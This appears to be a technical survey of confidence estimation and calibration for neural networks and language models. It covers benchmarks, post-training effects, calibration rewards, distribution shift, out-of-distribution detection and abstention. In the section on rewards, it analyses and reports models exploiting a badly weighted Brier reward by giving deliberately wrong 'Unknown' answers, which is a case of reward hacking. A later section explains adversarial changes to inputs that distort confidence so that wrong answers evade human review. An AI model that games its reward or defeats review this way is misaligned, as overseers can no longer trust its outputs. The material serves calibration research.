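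Low agreement therefore has more than one possible cause. A system that sends every low-agreement question to a search engine or a person will waste effort on questions that have many good answers. A better system would first check whether a question accepts several answers or needs clarification, and use agreement only on the rest.

### Calibration of frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, is one of the few widely used benchmarks that report calibration along with accuracy. Scale AI, which helps run it, calculates the calibration error from each model's stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

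The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from 18 February 2026, some of which appear below. The last column is for comparison, since a model that gave every answer a confidence of 100% would have a calibration error equal to its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
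| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini was the most accurate model, but its calibration error was only slightly lower than if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Claude and GPT-5 Pro did better by this standard but were also severely overconfident. Errors in the exam may account for some of this overconfidence. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a confident, correct answer to such a question is marked as a confident mistake.

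Accuracy on the exam has risen well above these levels since February, so the calibration errors may not describe the frontier models of late 2026. Anthropic reports how often one of these newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1, declines to answer, which is only indirect evidence of calibration. When answering factual questions from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, about half of the additional answers were right.

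### How post-training changes confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, then goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Müller and colleagues compared models before and after post-training using the probabilities of the answer labels A to D. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one label for almost every question, and ECE got worse in most model families, though not in Mistral's.

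Giving nearly every answer a probability of 0.999 is a more serious problem than ordinary overconfidence, because the probabilities then barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model instead gives right answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, temperature scaling can lower both values and keep the difference. Among reasoning models, label probabilities varied by developer. They were as extreme in gpt-oss and Magistral as in instruction-tuned models, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning and kept more moderate probabilities.

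In Tao and colleagues' 80-model study, post-training improved all three confidence measures in the Qwen3 models, which seems to contradict this. But their token score covered a whole written response rather than a single label, and a model without post-training is often poor at following a request to state its confidence. Qwen3 was also one of the families in which Müller and colleagues found that post-training did less damage. The effect of post-training therefore depends on the training method and the confidence measure used.

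Reinforcement learning gives a clearer reason for confidence to rise. During this post-training, the model generates answers to problems and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, for a certain type of question, a model answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and that these are also the chances of each being right. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answered X, its expected reward would be 0.6. The training therefore pushes the probability of X towards 1, although X is right only 60% of the time. If this went far enough, nearly all samples would be X, so agreement among them would also stop being a useful measure of confidence.

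Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how training Qwen3-8B on mathematical problems affected its confidence. The model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from a 2024 competition. Across five sets of problems, an overconfidence score based only on groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. However, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and narrowed the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

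The reported overconfidence scores are difficult to interpret because they are larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula. The drop in discrimination is easier to interpret. After training, the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. The model was right more often, but its confidence was less useful for finding the answers that were still wrong.

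### Rewards that discourage guessing

Kalai and others (2025) argue that grading answers simply as right or wrong encourages models to guess. "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. A model that maximises its score should therefore never answer "I don't know".

Their alternative, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, is to penalise wrong answers according to a chosen confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

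p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, and answering with a 70% chance scores −0.2, so it is better to abstain.

Damani and others (2025) instead ask the model to state a confidence q with every answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². With a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

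p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest, at p², when the model reports q = p. Because p² rises with p, the model still benefits from being right more often. Raising its chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.36.

This reward is closely related to Kalai and others' thresholds. Suppose a model with confidence q takes a separate quiz for every threshold t between 0 and 1, and answers whenever t is below q. If each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), the model's total score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which are exactly the rewards that Damani and others use.

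Too large a Brier penalty can reward deliberately wrong answers. If the penalty has weight k, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2, this is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half. At p = 0.3, for example, it is −0.12, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which earns 0. For any k up to 1, the expected reward never falls as p rises, so answering wrongly on purpose brings no benefit.

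Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small models, including Qwen2.5-3B. Their datasets included BigMath and DeepMath, which contain mathematical problems, and HotpotQA-Modified, which has questions about supplied texts. They removed some of the texts from HotpotQA-Modified.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
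| Correctness only | 75.5% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty, weight 1 | 74.8% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| With Brier penalty, weight 2 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to that from ordinary training. With a weight of 2, accuracy collapsed on DeepMath and fell most steeply on the harder HotpotQA-Modified questions, as the theory predicts. Models trained with such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But accuracy on BigMath hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. So the formula identifies the risk that a model will exploit the reward, but doesn't determine when a model will learn to do so.

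Training with a correct incentive can still reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward and compared it with a model that also stated its confidence but was rewarded only for correctness. The Brier-trained model had a much lower ECE (0.139 versus 0.372) and slightly lower average accuracy (56.5% versus 57.4%). Its accuracy was considerably lower on the 2024 competition problems (32.8% versus 40.0%) but higher on three of the other four sets.

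They attribute such losses to a conflict between the two goals. When a model is overconfident, changes that lower its confidence tend to work against changes that raise its accuracy. They therefore reward two parts of the response separately. They reward the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness, and the confidence tokens for being close to a target that combines the correctness of this response with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. This gave an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128.

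The confidence reward uses the absolute difference from the target and, as Tan and colleagues note, is not a proper score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones. The model then gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.8, which is above its 60% chance of being right. The good experimental results suggest this bias was small in practice, but it is worth checking on new tasks.

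Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may also improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests such a step, called CalibSFT. When stated confidence was averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer, CalibSFT reduced ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar benchmarks and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

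### What models learn from confidence training

A model can learn to predict its accuracy by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right, or by learning to detect whether its probability is concentrated on one answer. To distinguish between these, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Each model had a low-rank adapter and a probe on its final activations, and the test questions came from topics absent from training.

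Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers calculated the consistency of each answer, which is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly. Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong option. On medical questions, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency but only 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

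The same pattern appeared in tests on other datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy for questions similar to the training data and closer to consistency for less similar ones. The models also learned consistency before accuracy during training.

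On topics far from its training data, a trained confidence estimate is largely a substitute for sampling that needs one run instead of ten, but it will miss many of the same confident errors. The researchers suggest that a model's internal state may support a false answer as strongly as a true one, in which case nothing inside the model would reveal the mistake. Liang and colleagues found that hidden states helped most with confident errors, which is a reason not to rule out better internal signals, although they trained and tested their probes on the same kinds of question.

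### Choosing a method and checking it

For questions that require long reasoning and have a definite answer, agreement among about ten sampled answers is the best-supported measure of confidence. If sampling takes too much computation, a percentage stated by the model is a reasonable first choice for short factual questions, but it needs testing on the particular model and can change when the prompt is reworded. P(True) and token probabilities are worth trying on models whose post-training hasn't pushed these probabilities to extremes. A probe or confidence training makes sense for someone with access to the model's weights, many labelled answers and a stable set of topics.

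A few hundred labelled answers are enough to find the main problems with a model's confidence values. A histogram of the values is a good first check. If nearly all of them are the same, no later correction will make them informative. If they vary and rank answers well but are generally too high, Platt scaling can correct them.

An evaluation of sampling should measure the share of wrong answers on which all samples agree, because more samples are unlikely to catch these errors. Finding them requires an outside check, such as a search or a calculation. The evaluation should also examine right answers with low agreement. If most of them come from questions with several acceptable answers, the system should handle those questions separately. An evaluation of a trained estimate should test it on a topic left out of training, since a good result on familiar topics may mean only that the model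 has learned which topics it usually gets right.

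## Testing confidence on changed, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A good score on held-out data shows only that confidence is reliable for inputs like those in training. After deployment, a camera lens may get dirty, a customer may upload a picture of something the network has no class for, or someone may alter an input to mislead the system. A good confidence estimate should behave differently in each case, so each needs its own test.

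### How to run each test

Altered inputs of familiar classes, such as blurred photographs of cats and dogs, still have a right answer. A good estimate stays calibrated on them, so if blur lowers accuracy from 95% to 70%, average confidence should fall to about 70% too. To test this, an evaluator freezes the network and any correction, applies the change at several strengths, and plots accuracy, average confidence and a proper score at each. Refitting the temperature on blurred images would make the test unrealistic, because nobody has labelled examples of a change they didn't foresee.

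An input from outside the known classes, such as a horse shown to the same network, has no correct label among the network's options, so the test measures whether unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Besides AUROC, researchers often report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95). They set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. Even with a low FPR95, most rejected inputs can be familiar ones if unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 17% rejects 83 of them along with 495 familiar inputs, so only about one in seven rejected inputs is unfamiliar.

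To test confidence under deliberate changes to an input, the tester sets a limit on the size of the change, for example a hundredth of the brightness range per pixel, and searches within it for the change that distorts confidence most. Random noise of the same size is a much weaker test, because an attacker would not choose the change at random.

### The 2019 reference experiment

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of confidence under distribution shift that later studies use as a reference point. They compared ordinary softmax confidence, temperature scaling, MC dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight. They also tested dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. They corrupted each image test set in 16 ways at five strengths,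 producing 80 altered versions. For temperature scaling, they chose the temperature using uncorrupted held-out images.

The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over the altered test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
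| MC dropout | 0.021, 0.034, 0.174 | 0.017, 0.043, 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069, 0.136, 0.292 | 0.034, 0.071, 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.029, 0.064, 0.187 | Not tested |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031, 0.037, 0.110 | 0.022, 0.032, 0.053 |

Temperature scaling lost much of its benefit as the shift grew. On ImageNet, it reduced ECE relative to softmax confidence by 46% at the lower quartile but only 21% at the upper quartile, while the ensemble reduced it by 61% and 68%. A single temperature corrects for the overconfidence found on ordinary images, but corruption adds more.

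ECE alone overstates the benefit of MC dropout. On ImageNet, dropout brought confidence closer to accuracy, but its median Brier score, which measures the overall quality of the probabilities, was 0.754, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.733. The ensemble did better, at 0.667.

Larger ensembles continued to improve, but five members gave most of the gain. To test whether ensembles did well only because they had more weights, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the comparison with a five-member ensemble is close to fair. This is some of the best evidence that training networks separately helps beyond adding weights, though it covers only one small architecture.

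The text experiment trained a classifier on ten of the twenty topics in the 20 Newsgroups collection, then tested it on messages about the other ten. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics, and temperature scaling hardly raised entropy. In a similar test with DNA from ten known and 60 unknown kinds of bacteria, ensembles again did best. Even so, when the test data mixed known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

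The advertising data consisted of 37 million records for predicting clicks. The researchers simulated change by replacing categories in the records with random new ones. Here temperature scaling worsened the median Brier score, from 0.385 without correction to 0.391. Ensembles had the best Brier scores at most levels of change, but MC dropout did better once more than 60% of the categories were random. The ensemble's median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's 0.097, while dropout's was 0.085. Ensembles were clearly better calibrated on images, but this advantage therefore doesn't apply to every kind of data.

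Rankings of methods on easy tests were also misleading. Variational inference was the most reliable method on handwritten digits that had been heavily rotated or shifted, but the researchers found it hard to get working on larger datasets.

### When calibration error falls as the inputs get worse

Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern in newer networks. They compared ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT with the older ResNet, vision transformer and Swin designs. They tested the networks on ImageNet photographs altered with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and on two sets of unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer images collected by ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

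On ordinary ImageNet, all three newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 versus 0.038). As corruption grew, the older networks' ECE rose, as it had in 2019, but the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

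Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, which pushes a network towards overconfidence. If the network starts out underconfident, the two errors cancel for a while, so the fall in ECE doesn't mean that confidence was tracking accuracy. The invented figures below illustrate this, with a correction that adds 9 percentage points to every average confidence.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Corrected confidence | Gap |
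|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Mild | 78% | 73% | −5 | 82% | +4 |
| Moderate | 68% | 68% | 0 | 77% | +9 |
| Strong | 50% | 60% | +10 | 69% | +19 |

Between the first row and the last, this network's accuracy falls by 36 points but its confidence falls by only 17. Without correction, it still looks perfectly calibrated under moderate corruption, because its initial underconfidence offsets the slower fall in confidence. The correction removes that underconfidence, which fixes the first row but makes the last two worse.

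In tests on real networks, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 on ordinary images and also improved its calibration on ImageNet-V2, but worsened it on ImageNet-A. For EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 at corruption level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, compared with no correction. Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible, also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. Correction improved calibration for ResNet and the vision transformer on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

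Cancellation seems to explain only part of the newer networks' advantage. They moved less towards overconfidence than the older networks, and ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption. After correction, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. However, ImageNet-A is an unfair test for ResNet-50, because its images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them.

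A signed score reveals the cancellation. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, remove the absolute value from ECE:

signed ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (acc_b − conf_b)

The signed score equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so it is positive for an underconfident network and negative for an overconfident one. In the invented example, the score goes from +0.09 to −0.10 as corruption increases, and that total change is a better measure of robustness than the ECE at any one level. Overconfidence on some inputs can still cancel underconfidence on others, so Seligmann and colleagues report the signed and unsigned scores together.

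Results differed again on medical images, where Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (BEiT and the vision transformer). They used four datasets of 780 to 109,309 images, covering breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on all four. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network.

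The falling ECE on ImageNet is therefore not a fixed property of the newer architectures. Hekler and colleagues suspect that ECE fell because of extensive pretraining on similar photographs, but they did not vary pretraining, architecture and regularisation separately. Anyone fine-tuning one of these networks for a new field should measure its calibration again on the kinds of changed inputs expected there.

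### Shifts from real use

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce at different strengths, but real changes often affect several things at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new locations. On five of them, Daxberger and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than an ordinary network and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles.

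Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of Bayesian methods on six WILDS datasets. Training several networks with the same approximate Bayesian method and averaging their predictions generally improved both accuracy and calibration. These ensembles did not help when fine-tuning large language transformers, where SWAG gave the best calibration. They also found that much of the drop in performance on slides from new hospitals came from batch normalisation, so a poor result under shift may have a cause that no uncertainty method addresses.

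Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed recent study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including X-rays from different scanners and populations, retinal photographs from different clinics, and a switch from photographs to other kinds of image. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied afterwards. A comparison of model sizes indicated that the improvement came from pretraining rather than size.

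The most effective correction for a single network was temperature scaling with pictures of textures, such as fabric or bark, added to the held-out set, about one for every ten ordinary examples. The textures were unrelated to the tasks, but they improved calibration under shift even for medical images. This method did at least as well as a more complex one designed for shifted data.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so the textures can't have enabled it to distinguish shifted inputs from ordinary ones. They probably just raised the temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs. That would also explain why calibration on ordinary data often got worse. The method suits systems that will mostly receive shifted inputs, but not systems that will rarely receive them.

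Label smoothing combined with a penalty on confident outputs gave the best uncorrected probabilities under shift. On two of the tasks, this combination halved ECE compared with ordinary cross-entropy. When the probabilities were corrected after training, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

Ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted data. Correcting each member before averaging gave better calibration than correcting the average on shifted data, but worse calibration on ordinary data. Fitting the temperature to the averaged prediction is therefore right only if future inputs will resemble the held-out data. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, with an ordinary temperature fitted to each member, gave the best results overall.

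Unfamiliar inputs may be harder to detect in hospital records than in images. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care and tested softmax confidence, MC dropout, variational inference and several kinds of ensemble. In one test, they multiplied a single measurement by 10 to 10,000, as a recording error might. For most methods, the AUROC for detecting corrupted records from their uncertainty fell well below 0.5 as the error grew, which means that corrupted records usually received lower uncertainty than genuine ones. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks far from their training data helps explain this. A range check on each measurement would catch most such errors.

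In another test, the researchers left whole groups of patients out of training, such as those with a particular ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis. No method reliably flagged the excluded groups, except for newborns, whose measurements differed most. Failing to flag a group is harmful only if the predictions for it are also worse, so this test needs accuracy and calibration for each group alongside the detection score.

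### Inputs of no known class

OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, divides its tests by difficulty. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures of different classes, as a "near" test, and handwritten digits and house numbers as "far" tests. Results on far tests are a poor predictor of results on near tests.

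Recent benchmarks extend the tests to other fields. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 23 detectors on OpenOOD, on medical images (OpenMIBOOD) and on industrial images of products such as almonds and wheat (ICONIC-444). The table gives the average AUROC in percent for some of the detectors.

| Detector | OpenOOD | Medical | Industrial |
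|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 |
| GRAM (correlations between features in each layer) | 87.5 | 75.1 | 97.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised features | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, layers weighted using unfamiliar examples | 74.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| PRISM (all layers combined) | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 |

Softmax confidence is a reasonable baseline on everyday photographs but close to guessing on medical images. On videos of surgery, its AUROC was 40%, so confidence tended to be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Early layers of the network helped with some medical shifts, while later layers were better for ImageNet. The version that learned its layer weights from unfamiliar examples did best on medical images but reached only 54% on ImageNet.

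PRISM, Krumpl and colleagues' own method, joins the features from several layers into one vector and measures how far that vector is from the training data, without using unfamiliar examples. Its strong average supports using several layers, but other groups still need to test the method.

All these benchmarks depend on correct labels, and some supposedly unfamiliar images show a known class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) used the opposite error to build a harder test. They searched ImageNet's own validation set for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Two or three people checked each image, and 655 pictures remained.

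They then ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in their study. The best detector for each test had an FPR95 of 1.2% on a set of plants, 16.9% on NINCO (a carefully cleaned benchmark from 2023) and 65.0% on the new images, so even the best detector accepted almost two-thirds of the new images as familiar. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since nobody could pick the best detector in advance. But the new images are also unusually hard, because people had already mistaken each one for an ImageNet class. The 65.0% therefore shows that detectors can fail on close relatives of known classes, but it doesn't estimate their usual error rate.

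Models that match images to text did better when they also had names for things outside the known classes. When a language model supplied names of close relatives of each class, the best FPR95 fell to 51.3%. With the true names of the unfamiliar objects, it fell to 6.0%. The image features evidently contained enough information to separate most of the pictures, but the models needed the right names to use it. A team that can name the likely confusions in its field, such as harmless growths that resemble a tumour, could supply those names.

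### Deliberate changes

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in its logits. Take a two-class model in which the gap between the logits is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, choosing the direction by the sign of its weight, the gap moves by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. This can lower the confidence of a correct answer with a gap of 4 from 0.98 to 0.72 without changing the answer. The attacker can also raise the confidence of a wrong answer with a gap of 0.5 from 0.62 to 0.97.

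Deep networks aren't linear, but an attacker can use their gradients near each input in a similar way, to find changes that lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. If a system refers every case with a confidence below 0.8 to a person, the attack causes right answers to be reviewed and wrong ones to be accepted. A better-known attack also changes the answer, leaving the network confident in the wrong class.

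Temperature scaling does not defend against the same attack, which still lowers confidence in the right answer from 0.88 to 0.61 at a temperature of 2. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to raise its loss, generally makes it more resistant to changes of the same kind and size. It often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs by some amount and does not guarantee protection against other changes.

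Another defence limits how quickly the outputs can change. If no permitted alteration can move a two-class logit gap m by more than B, confidence must stay between

1 / (1 + exp(−(m − B))) and 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + B))).

With m = 4 and B = 1, that range is 0.95 to 0.99. The guarantee covers only changes up to the chosen size. For large networks, the provable B is often too big to be useful, and lowering it tends to reduce accuracy.

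A defence that keeps a network's answer stable may still let an attacker change its confidence, so the search for adversarial inputs should target confidence directly. It should also cover every part of the system. An attacker with access to an ensemble can follow the gradient of the average prediction, and a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs gives the attacker another score to manipulate.

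### Reworded instructions and equivalent answers

With language models, an input can change its wording without changing its meaning. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, using short factual questions from four datasets. They measured three properties:

- Robustness: confidence should stay the same when the instruction changes from, say, "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", as long as the model's answer means the same.
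- Stability: different wordings of the same answer should get the same confidence.
- Sensitivity: answers with different meanings should get different confidence.

The first two scores are 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence values. For sensitivity, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and compared the confidence of answers with the most common meaning to that of answers with the rarest. If every "Vienna" answer has a confidence of 0.8 and the only "Prague" answer has 0.3, the sensitivity for that question is 0.5.

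A confidence estimator can be well calibrated and still not help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. In one simulation, an estimator based only on the difficulty of each question had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its sensitivity was zero because it gave every answer to a question the same confidence.

The table gives average results on PopQA, one of the four datasets. One probe reads the model's activations at the end of the question and the other at the end of the answer.

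| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The same, after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe on the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

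Most methods were robust and stable but barely sensitive to the answer. The probe on the question had the lowest ECE of these six methods but no sensitivity, because it is applied before the model writes an answer. Stated percentages hardly changed when the instruction changed, which is reassuring, but they also hardly changed when the answer did.

Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, because two different answers may both be wrong and should then both get low confidence. Sensitivity also depends on how widely a method spreads its confidence values. Platt scaling reduced sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04 without changing the AUROC, because it compressed the values but kept their order. A more useful measure for choosing between candidate answers would be how often the right one gets the higher confidence.

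### Which methods pass which tests

| Test | Best-supported choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs of known classes | Ensembles | Temperature scaling loses its benefit as corruption grows |
| Real shifts in images of known classes | Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained networks, with each member corrected first | Better calibration under shift often means worse calibration on ordinary data |
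| Clearly unfamiliar inputs | Feature distance, preferably from several layers | Softmax confidence is unreliable on medical images |
| Close relatives of known classes | None is reliable, but naming likely confusions helps | Even the best detectors miss more than half of the hardest cases |
| Deliberate changes | Adversarial training or provable limits, for small changes only | Corrections after training give no protection |
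| Reworded instructions | Almost all the methods tested | High scores are easy for a method that ignores the answer |
| Different answers to one question | P(True) or token probabilities | Probes on the question give every answer the same confidence |

Most of this evidence comes from still images with a single label, and tests of numerical predictions are much rarer. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, describe a collection of real shifts in weather, translation and driving data, but their own results are for decision trees. Their simplest check, which also works for neural networks, is that the root mean squared error divided by the square root of the mean predicted variance should stay close to 1 as the data change.

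The language tests used English questions with short answers and reworded only the instruction. They did not measure how confidence changes when a user rewords the question itself, switches language or asks for long reasoning. They also excluded agreement among sampled answers, because the scores themselves rely on comparing several samples.

None of these experiments tracks one system through months of gradual drift or tests how a detector handles a familiar object in a badly corrupted image. The most direct way to test confidence under such changes, and to test prediction sets whose guarantees assume unchanged data, is to regularly label a sample of recent inputs.

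## Using confidence to abstain or to give a set of answers

A system can answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstain, leaving the case to a person. The threshold should depend on how bad an error is compared with a referral. The system can also return a set of all the plausible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing this set that guarantees how often it includes the right answer.

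### The threshold rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, a right answer has a loss of 0, and referring a case to a person has a loss of 1. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 10(1 − p). This is less than 1 only when p is above 0.9, so the system should answer when p is above 0.9 and refer the case otherwise. In general, the threshold is 1 − c, where c is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error.

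This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p is on. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold.

Overconfidence can make the rule accept answers that should be referred. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, each has an average loss of 1.5, which is more than the loss from referral. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

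Separate thresholds also make sense when some errors are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed tumour, 5 to a false alarm and 2 to a referral. The system should report a tumour if its probability is above 0.6, rule one out only if it is below 0.02, and refer all other cases to a doctor.

Human reviewers may also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 5% of referred cases and an error costs 10, the expected cost of a referral rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the confidence threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.85. The reviewers' error rate should be measured on referred cases, which are usually harder than average.

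### Choosing a threshold from held-out data

When calibration is doubtful, the simplest solution is to use the confidence values only to rank the answers rather than treat them as probabilities. A developer can then calculate the total loss from errors and referrals on held-out data for each possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

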